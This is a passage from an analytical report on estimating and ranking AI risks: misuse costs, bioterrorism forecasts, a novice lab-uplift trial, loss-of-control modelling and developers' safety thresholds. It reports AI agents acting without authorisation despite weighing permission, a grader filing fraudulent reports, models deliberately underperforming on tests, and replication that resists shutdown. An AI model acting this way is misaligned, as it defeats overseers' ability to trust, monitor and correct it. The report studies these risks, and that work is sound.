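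A ranking by proportional increase also differs from a ranking by added damage. The fourfold increase in the worked example adds $199 million a year, whereas a 10% increase in a crime that already costs $10 billion adds $1 billion. Neither ranking measures catastrophic risk. SaferAI's ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, so they probably understate rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those separately.

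The cyber study advises against basing decisions on its exact figures at this stage. Its results are meant to give experts specific numbers to dispute. They may still be useful for some choices before experts agree on the numbers. As Jackson and colleagues note, two models can give very different figures for yearly damage but rank two safeguards in the same order, which is all that someone choosing between those safeguards needs.

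### Two estimates of biological risk

Cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers have at least some data for a baseline, but deliberate epidemics are harder to establish a baseline for. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated only the risk of an epidemic started by a single attacker or a very small group. His model has six parameters, ranging from the number of people with the relevant abilities, through the chances that someone tries and succeeds, to the number of deaths if an epidemic follows. Where no direct record existed, he used case studies, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey.

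He then asked what would change if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary laboratory skills and helped with planning, with no added safeguards. The brackets give 90% ranges.

| | Without this AI | With this AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

Righetti estimates that the additional 12,000 expected deaths a year are equivalent to a loss of about $100 billion. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

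The overlap between the two ranges for the chance of an epidemic does not mean that AI might make no difference, because both ranges depend on some of the same uncertain quantities, such as how many people would ever try to cause one. If Righetti has overestimated that number tenfold, both probabilities fall tenfold and the increase is still about sevenfold. The ratio is therefore better supported than either probability, but comparing this risk with that of a cyberattack or a loss of control requires the probabilities themselves.

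The second estimate, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, came from forecasts of the overall risk rather than a model of steps. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached particular abilities. The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

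According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The yearly risk was not necessarily 1.5% as a result, because the experts were imagining a world in which AI had advanced much faster than they expected, and they may have raised their estimates partly because of other dangers in that world. Some might also have decided, on learning that AI had passed the test, that it measured less than they had thought.

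Forecasters expect risk to grow more slowly than laboratory skill, perhaps because skill is only one of several obstacles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, when asked about a trial of novices doing laboratory work, forecasters associated a future fivefold improvement from AI with only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak.

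The 2025 forecast also covered safeguards. In a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to do the relevant laboratory work, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their most advanced models' weights private and made the models' restrictions hard to evade, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The safeguards removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the 0.3% baseline, or about nine tenths. That is a strong argument for the safeguards, provided that developers of comparable models do not publish their weights.

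The two studies agree fairly well. Righetti's probabilities are lower, as they should be for a narrower kind of event, and AI multiplies the risk by about seven in one study and five in the other. The studies are not fully independent, though, since the institute helped run Righetti's forecasting survey.

Both are well below the Delphi panel's 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, since a risk of 1.5% a year comes to about 7% over five years. As with the LEAP forecasts, part of the gap must come from the other harms the panel counted. But the comparison also suggests that people give lower figures when asked about a specific event with a stated death toll.

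### Coarser estimates for more risks

SaferAI and Righetti each examined a few scenarios in detail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) covered many more in less detail in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They write that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

An assessor using this method works through a structured list of an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor imagines each item at the highest level plausible for that system, holds everything else fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor considers both that the AI may do something harmful very competently and that it may fail at something people depend on. The assessor then turns each answer into a pathway from the system to a harm and divides the pathway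 into steps. The pathway can include ways the harm spreads, such as many hospitals adopting similar models that all make the same mistake.

Murray and colleagues, who review the method, give its suggested formula for the likelihood of a pathway:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone does).

Assessors choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each covering roughly an order of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card, which can group the same pathways under different headings for a regulator and a developer. This would make it possible to check, as suggested earlier, whether a risk stays near the top under several sets of categories.

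The bands resemble the rows and columns of a risk matrix, but each one is a range of probabilities or amounts of harm. An assessor can therefore multiply them to get expected harm, which is not possible with scores from 1 to 10. The resulting range is wide. To use invented bands, a scenario that has a yearly probability between 0.1% and 1% and would kill between 100,000 and a million people has an expected harm of 100 to 10,000 deaths a year. Two scenarios in these bands could differ in expected harm by a factor of 100 and still receive the same estimate.

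Bands may be about as precise as the evidence on AI risks allows. Righetti's 90% range for the chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, almost a hundredfold difference. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that bands help to avoid false precision when an event has no precedent. A ranking made from bands would have a few broad tiers and leave the order within each tier undecided.

### Why loss of control is harder to model

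Every risk quantified so far in this section is a misuse risk. Murray and colleagues believe their method would also work for loss of control, which likewise involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Carlucci and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that every stage of the process breaks down. Jakub Kryś, a SaferAI researcher, co-wrote both the cyber study and the paper by Carlucci and colleagues, so the two views do not come from rival camps.

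Carlucci and colleagues give three reasons. Cybersecurity specialists share a catalogue of the steps in an attack, but there is no established equivalent for loss of control. No catastrophic loss of control has happened, so there is no historical rate to start from. And tests of a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has the choice, are still too immature to produce reliable numbers.

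Biological misuse also lacks a standard catalogue of steps, according to Jackson and colleagues, and has very few precedents. But Righetti could at least study people who had attempted similar crimes, and human motives change slowly. For misuse, the middle term in the formula above is the chance that a person with a capability uses it to do harm. For loss of control, it is the chance that the AI acts against its developers' wishes. That chance can change with every round of training, and benchmarks of hacking or biology skills do not measure it.

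Loss of control over AI also lacks a useful baseline. An expert who knows that a crime succeeds 6% of the time can start from that rate when judging what AI would add. Loss of control over AI can't happen without AI, so its baseline is zero, and experts have to estimate the entire risk directly instead of multiplying a known rate.

Murray and colleagues warn that tests may understate a model's abilities, either because testers put in too little effort or because the model deliberately underperforms. This would lower every estimate based on those tests, including estimates of misuse. The problem is worse for loss of control, because a model that hides its abilities is already showing the kind of behaviour the researchers are trying to predict. Using language models as simulated experts would be especially awkward for estimating this risk.

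"Attempts per actor per year" has no obvious meaning for a gradual loss of control, which may lack a triggering event. Because of such difficulties, Carlucci and colleagues used STPA instead of estimating probabilities.

Other researchers have begun to work on the missing measurements. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) assigns models a loss-of-control score and tests whether it predicts failures in contained simulations, since waiting for a real loss of control would be unsafe. The simulations cover risks from individual models, competition, covert behaviour and groups of interacting models. For each type of risk, the study ran 13 models through five scenarios, each in 20 versions that differed only in surface details. This gave 65 failure rates per type, one for each model in each scenario, to compare with the scores.

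A score that predicted these failures well could serve as a key risk indicator for the step in a causal model at which an AI starts to act harmfully. Researchers would still have to estimate how often real deployments resemble the simulations, whether people would notice in time, and how much damage would follow. The 65 results also come from only 13 models, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent results would. The study partly addresses this by also checking whether the score tracks failures across scenarios for the same model.

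For now, a ranking built from causal models will tend to place risks higher if they are easier to model. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds, because any set of scenarios covers only part of a risk, and that part may differ greatly between risks. As an invented example, suppose misuse has a true yearly risk of 1% and researchers have modelled 60% of it, while loss of control has a true risk of 2% and they have modelled 10%. The published figures would be 0.6% and 0.2%, and the smaller risk would rank first. Nobody knows the real shares, but a modeller can ask experts to estimate how much of each risk the scenarios leave out, and publish that estimate next to the total. If they estimate that most of a risk is missing, as they probably would for loss of control, a wide range is a better entry in the ranking than a low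 number or a blank.

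## Whether the estimates are reliable enough to act on

Causal models of biological risk assume that AI helps people without laboratory training do work they could not otherwise do, and researchers can test this assumption directly. The non-profit Active Site did so in the summer of 2025, in what was then the largest public trial of its kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

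### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could search the internet, but only one group, of 77 people, could also use language models. They had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their work did not know which group had produced it.

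Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A gap that small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759). But the group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further through each procedure. In an analysis outside their original plan, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean a lower chance of success with the models, to 2.62.

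The trial could have missed a real effect because so few people in either group succeeded. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates it actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who had thought "no effect" and "doubled odds" equally likely should therefore still give the doubling a chance of about 40%:

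0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) = 0.40.

The chance of a non-significant result is about 0.95 if the models have no effect and 0.64 if they double the odds.

### What forecasters had expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table gives their median forecasts of the share of participants in each study group who would complete the core tasks. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

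| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial is much stronger evidence against these forecasts than against a modest effect. At a success rate of 27%, about 21 people with models would have completed the core tasks, but only four did.

The superforecasters came closest. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, and one experiment can't establish that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject, but the result weakens Saeri and colleagues' case for a panel of specialists.

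Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. They also re-estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

A small revision was reasonable, since the trial had low statistical power and many other steps lie between laboratory skill and an epidemic. But the revision was tiny compared with the disagreement among the forecasters, whose estimates in the first survey had a middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The trial also didn't show whose estimate to trust. The 15 people who best predicted its results gave a median of 0.18%, close to everyone else's.

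The forecasters also predicted what a repeat of the trial would find. Their median forecast for the group with language models was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a narrow range given that their previous median had been five times too high.

### Newer models and more skilled users

Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. How far the results apply to later models depends largely on why the 2025 models didn't help. If novices failed because they lacked manual skill, better advice in writing may not help them much, but a better model could help a lot if the advice was wrong.

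There is evidence for both explanations. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were already about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results. This suggests that the difficulty was in the laboratory work. In Active Site's trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to put into words.

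However, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also part of the problem. They reviewed participants' conversations with the models and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before any bench work, participants had to choose suitable materials and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the group with models had got past choosing materials, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original analysis. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at bench work, so better advice would not necessarily have raised the others to that rate.

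Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They therefore think a new trial could find more uplift, the increase in what people can do with AI. This is a good reason to doubt the 7% forecast, although better advice does not necessarily mean that more novices would succeed in a laboratory.

Benchmarks can't replace new trials. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about the best models, whose recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks. The METR article proposes running trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, mostly in fixed costs, so adding another model would be cheap.

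The trial also tested only one threat model, a novice working alone. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts matter more because they will be the first to gain dangerous abilities from AI. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude for potentially dangerous research. The forecasters' small revision may therefore be about right for novices but a poor guide to the risk from the people most capable of causing an epidemic.

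### What incidents are evidence for

Loss of control has no equivalent of the Active Site trial, but researchers can learn something from incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving agents, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October, its disclosures page listed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In each case, a model had ignored instructions or done something its developers had not authorised and would not have wanted.

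Whether these cases justify ranking loss of control higher depends on which steps of the risk scenario they are evidence for. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on the steps above it.

| Step | Estimate before the disclosures | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes a harmful action without authority | 20% | 100% |
| Monitoring misses it for weeks | 20% | 80% |
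| It does catastrophic damage in that time | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| People cannot stop or reverse it | 10% | 10% |
| All four | 4 in a million | 80 in a million |

The disclosures establish that agents take unauthorised actions. Some cases were more than simple misunderstandings, because the model's written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission, and the model went ahead anyway.

The incidents are also good evidence that monitoring can fail. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an automated grader (a model that scores another model's work) did not consistently flag the behaviour. In another, on 6 October, a grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has suggested that automated graders rewarded successful cheating in earlier training. If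 he is right, weak grading helped cause both the bad behaviour and the failure to catch it.

The disclosures provide much less evidence about catastrophic damage. The reported harms, such as unauthorised downloads and a payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, were far from catastrophic. But 19 cases without a catastrophe are too few to show that the chance of one is small. Even if the cases were independent and typical, they would rule out only a chance above about 15% per incident, at 95% confidence. They can't distinguish 1% from 0.001%, and an estimate of catastrophic risk depends heavily on that difference.

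The evidence on the last step is mildly reassuring, because OpenAI could still correct its systems. It says it has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and has extended its monitoring. A more capable model might be harder to correct.

In the table, the disclosures raise the estimated risk twentyfold. But someone who already believed that agents would break rules and that monitors would often miss it has no reason to raise their estimate. The incidents should therefore reduce the disagreement between sceptics and worried researchers on the first two steps, but not on the other two.

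Incident counts do not give a failure rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs its staff examined or how many cases they missed. MacDonald's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026) describes a case OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its agents took over a German wiki forum. OpenAI responded that it was past time to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that misalignment without a security breach or measurable harm also falls outside the EU's reporting categories.

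The cluster in May and June could therefore reflect a fault in particular models or where OpenAI's reviewers looked. A ranking by number of published incidents would also place a failure mode higher if the companies that experience it are more open about their incidents.

### The case against using the numbers

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They start from the premise that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a probability is not a justification unless the forecaster can explain where it came from. They consider three possible sources for these estimates and reject each of them.

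A forecaster can start from past cases, as car insurers do. This requires a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to the one in question. Researchers have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers, for example, have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any on record. No comparable theory links the damage and frequency of AI incidents, so forecasters cannot extrapolate from the 19 OpenAI cases to a catastrophe in this way.

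The only remaining basis for the estimates is personal judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation rather than quantitative models.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record, which is often why people trust their judgement, can't show skill at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, but rounds anything below 1% up to 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster was better.

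They also expect the estimates to be biased upwards. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more drawn to forecasting it. Some scoring rules give an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, but only a very small one for overestimating the chance of a rare event. A forecaster who considers a wide range of probabilities plausible therefore has an incentive to report a figure near the top of that range.

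Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to forecasting AI's abilities or economic effects, which people can check within a few years.

The argument is convincing for precise probabilities of extinction but weaker for the other entries on a ranked list, because cyberattacks and parts of Righetti's bioterrorism estimate have a reference class. The claim of upward bias is also incomplete, because Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out most of the reasons why estimates might be too low. They say the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. That is a reasonable position on how governments should use their powers, but it doesn't make a low estimate more likely to be right.

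### Replies to the argument

In the discussion of the AI Snake Oil essay, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Englander accepted that policies should be worth having if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also be worth having if it is high.

A government that declines to estimate risks still sets priorities. If the EU's AI Office divided its safety staff equally among 24 risks, it would be acting as though an extra inspector were equally useful on each. If it waited for incidents, it would favour the failures that are easiest to notice. Either policy might be sensible, but officials should have to defend it as they would a numerical ranking. This argument is strongest for decisions about staff and research, which officials have to make anyway. It is weaker support for a costly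 ban, which a government can decline to impose.

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a more general case for probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman argues that forecasts show who has been right about AI progress and that they complement scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the point about AI progress, since they support that kind of forecast. But the 2022 tournament could not settle the harder question of whether being right about progress makes someone a better judge of catastrophe.

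Another reply is that an ordering can be more reliable than the estimates behind it, because some errors shift two estimates together without changing their order. But agreement on an ordering does not show that it is correct. Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists all expected the group with language models to do better in Active Site's trial, and it did not.

Some people also point to terrorism insurance, which covers attacks that have never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes adapting a US government exercise to AI. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what it would cost them. For one such attack, on nuclear power stations, the estimated losses came to more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs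 only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

The exercise would help with only part of a ranking. In Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, the Treasury supplies the scenario *s* and insurers estimate the harm *x*, but nobody has to estimate the probability *p*. Insurers who sell the cover need to set a price, but they don't have to price the worst cases in full because the government pays most of the losses above a threshold.

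Terrorism risk models have also been criticised as unreliable. Lyon, in *Modelling the unthinkable*, reports that a modelling company placed Washington in the highest of three risk tiers soon after the terrorism insurance law passed. The city's insurance regulator complained that such models were inherently unreliable because they tried to quantify human behaviour from too little data. Terrorism insurance has since become an established business, so a market can work with rough tiers if a government shares the losses. Insurers are less willing to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that pricing requires data on the frequency and size of losses, and that these data are missing.

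### How far apart two estimates must be

A short calculation shows when uncertainty makes an ordering useless. Suppose the best estimate of one risk is *r* times that of another, and each has a 90% range that runs from the estimate divided by *k* to the estimate multiplied by *k*. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the risk with the higher estimate really is larger is

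Φ(1.16 × ln *r* / ln *k*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

| Ratio of the estimates, *r* | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 77% | 61% | 55% | 53% |
| 2 | 98% | 77% | 64% | 57% |
| 10 | over 99% | 99% | 88% | 72% |

For a 90% chance that two risks are in the right order, the ratio of their estimates, *r*, has to be slightly larger than *k*, the factor within which each estimate is accurate. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI corresponds to a *k* of about 9, so another risk with similar uncertainty would need an estimate about eleven times higher or lower. In the Delphi study, the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 1.3 times that from competitive dynamics. Even if both figures were accurate to within a factor of three, the chance that they are in the right order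 would be only 61%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The estimates are therefore reliable enough to sort risks into broad tiers, but not to order neighbouring entries. Officials can reasonably treat a risk near the top of a list differently from one whose estimate is a tenth as high, if neither estimate is uncertain by much more than a factor of ten.

Shared errors can make an ordering more reliable. If two estimates differ by a factor of two and each has a *k* of 10, the chance that they are in the right order is 64% when their errors are independent. It rises to 87% when nine tenths of the variance in each comes from the same source. Estimates for two kinds of bioterrorism might share almost that much, since both depend on how many people would attempt an attack. Estimates for bioterrorism and loss of control have less in common, though both depend on how fast AI improves.

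Wide ranges also affect rankings by expected harm. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose one risk has a median estimate of 1,000 deaths a year and a *k* of 10, while another has a median of 100 and a *k* of 100. Under the same assumptions, there is a 77% chance that the first risk is larger. But the means are about 2,700 and 5,000 deaths a year, so the second risk ranks first by expected harm, because a small chance of very high death tolls raises its mean. That may be a good reason to fund research on the second risk, since a study could show that it is small, but it is a weaker reason to impose a permanent legal duty before anyone has done the study.

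## How developers turn ranked risks into thresholds

AI companies have to decide whether to train and release each new model, although nobody can reliably estimate the probability of catastrophe. Many leading developers rely on a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which severe risks the company tracks and what it does when a model becomes able to cause them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies.

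Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI chooses which risks to track and sets capability thresholds for each. These are levels of model ability at which OpenAI must add safeguards. It then tests its models against those thresholds.

For cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from only a broad goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. It must also have them while developing a Critical model, even one it doesn't plan to release.

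OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the policy covers and decides in advance which scores to treat as signs that a threshold is near. If the results are unclear, experts can investigate further, for example through laboratory studies. Attackers would try to get around a model's refusals, so OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses and gives it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

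OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and a second report that matches each route to harm with safeguards. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The process doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI tracks risks in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. It adds a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

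A risk is plausible if someone can identify the causal steps by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm. An attack with a known pathogen qualifies, because analysts can list what a novice would have to learn, obtain and do. OpenAI treats autonomous replication, in which a model spreads and gathers resources while resisting shutdown, as a "research category", which it studies but does not yet track. The company said its threat model for this risk was not mature enough, a reason that fits this criterion best. The criterion excludes vague fears, but it also favours risks whose steps people already know. Participants in the fault-tree experiments had the same bias when they overlooked missing branches.

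Testers can measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a target and seeing whether it breaks in. Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon is much harder, because the necessary expertise is classified. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories partly for this reason, though it also cited physical barriers such as access to fissile material. How hard a risk is to measure has no bearing on its size, so requiring risks to be measurable can exclude a large risk as easily as a small one.

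OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It dropped persuasion from its tracked list in 2025 because persuasion did not meet this definition, but the Delphi panel placed false information among its five most severe risks. Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as harm, since the panel's scale included damage to democracy, which OpenAI's definition leaves out.

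An outcome is net new if the same kind of attacker could not have achieved it at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021. A novice making a known biological weapon with AI's help would count, even though some experts could already make one. A criminal sending as many fraudulent emails as before, with only the spelling corrected by AI, would not.

This criterion is a yes-or-no version of risk added over the baseline. Fixing the baseline at 2021 prevents two companies from each calling their model harmless because the other's is available. But a separate clause partly restores that problem by letting OpenAI relax its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparable model without similar protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If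 every company adopted this clause, the least careful developer could set the standard for the rest.

The last criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately, or that no feasible remedy exists once the outcome occurs. An epidemic meets this criterion. OpenAI thinks self-improvement does too, because a sudden acceleration in AI research could be impossible to reverse. Mass unemployment normally wouldn't, because it would build up over years and governments could respond with benefits or retraining. Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify because each step may be reversible even though the final state is not. A company that waited for the irreversible stage would act too late to prevent it.

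OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five criteria, and its framework does not rank the risks that do. Of the Delphi panel's top five categories, OpenAI tracks much of the one for dangerous capabilities and the one for weapons and cyberattacks. It does not track competitive dynamics, power centralization or false information. Some of these omissions are practical, because a developer cannot test a model for a race between companies the way it can test for hacking skill. The list is therefore best read as the severe risks that OpenAI thinks it can detect in its own models.

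### How the lists compare

OpenAI has a second list in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which covers the company's legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and applies relevant parts of it in the newer document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU's code of practice. Comparing the three documents shows how much a list's purpose affects its contents.

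| Risk | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | METR, example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Covered | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Covered | Named, but no threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Covered | Covered |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked; other routes in research categories | Covered | Thresholds for AI research and for sabotage |
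| Manipulation or persuasion | Not tracked | Covered | Named, but threshold left blank |

OpenAI's list of risks based on its own criteria omits manipulation, but the list it wrote to meet legal requirements includes it. METR's template also includes manipulation but leaves each developer to define a measurable threshold, which is harder than listing the risk because the developer must choose a test and the score that should trigger action.

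Companies agree most about biological weapons. METR reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each concluded, as a precaution, that one of its models might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk. Anthropic and OpenAI also have thresholds for AI that accelerates research.

Thresholds with similar names can differ substantially. METR's example sets its AI-research threshold at a model that completes machine-learning projects of at least eight hours with 50% reliability, or that more than doubles researchers' speed. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps as much as giving each of the company's researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical threshold includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. The size of the harm also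 varies. METR's threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns attacks that could kill more than 100 people, whereas OpenAI starts from thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

### Measuring ability or measuring risk

A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm or probability above which an activity is unacceptable. For example, aviation regulators require each catastrophic failure condition on a large airliner to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

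Regulators derived this limit from past accidents. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure of 100 was an assumption, so even this threshold depends partly on how someone divided the failures.

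Nobody can confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by flying one aircraft, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of components and how they combine. If three independent systems each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model, and a long safe record with one model may not apply to its successor.

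The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised developers to set "risk thresholds" in advance, commit to safeguards at each, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were missing. The company thresholds above follow the same pattern but are mostly defined by model abilities.

The main argument for setting thresholds on abilities rather than on risk is that a developer can test an ability before release. In METR's example, a model reaches the cyber threshold when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A team can build such challenges and count the successes. Applying a risk threshold would also require estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how good the defences are and how much damage would follow. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI ran from 0.15% to 13%. If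 the limit were 1% a year, a company could use that range to argue that its risk was well below the limit, and a critic could use it to argue that the risk was well above. A company that wanted to release its model would have an incentive to choose favourable assumptions.

The objection is that two models with the same ability can carry very different risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 100,000 would attempt a mass attack and that a model gives each attempt a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. If 10,000 people can use the model, the expected number of successful attacks is

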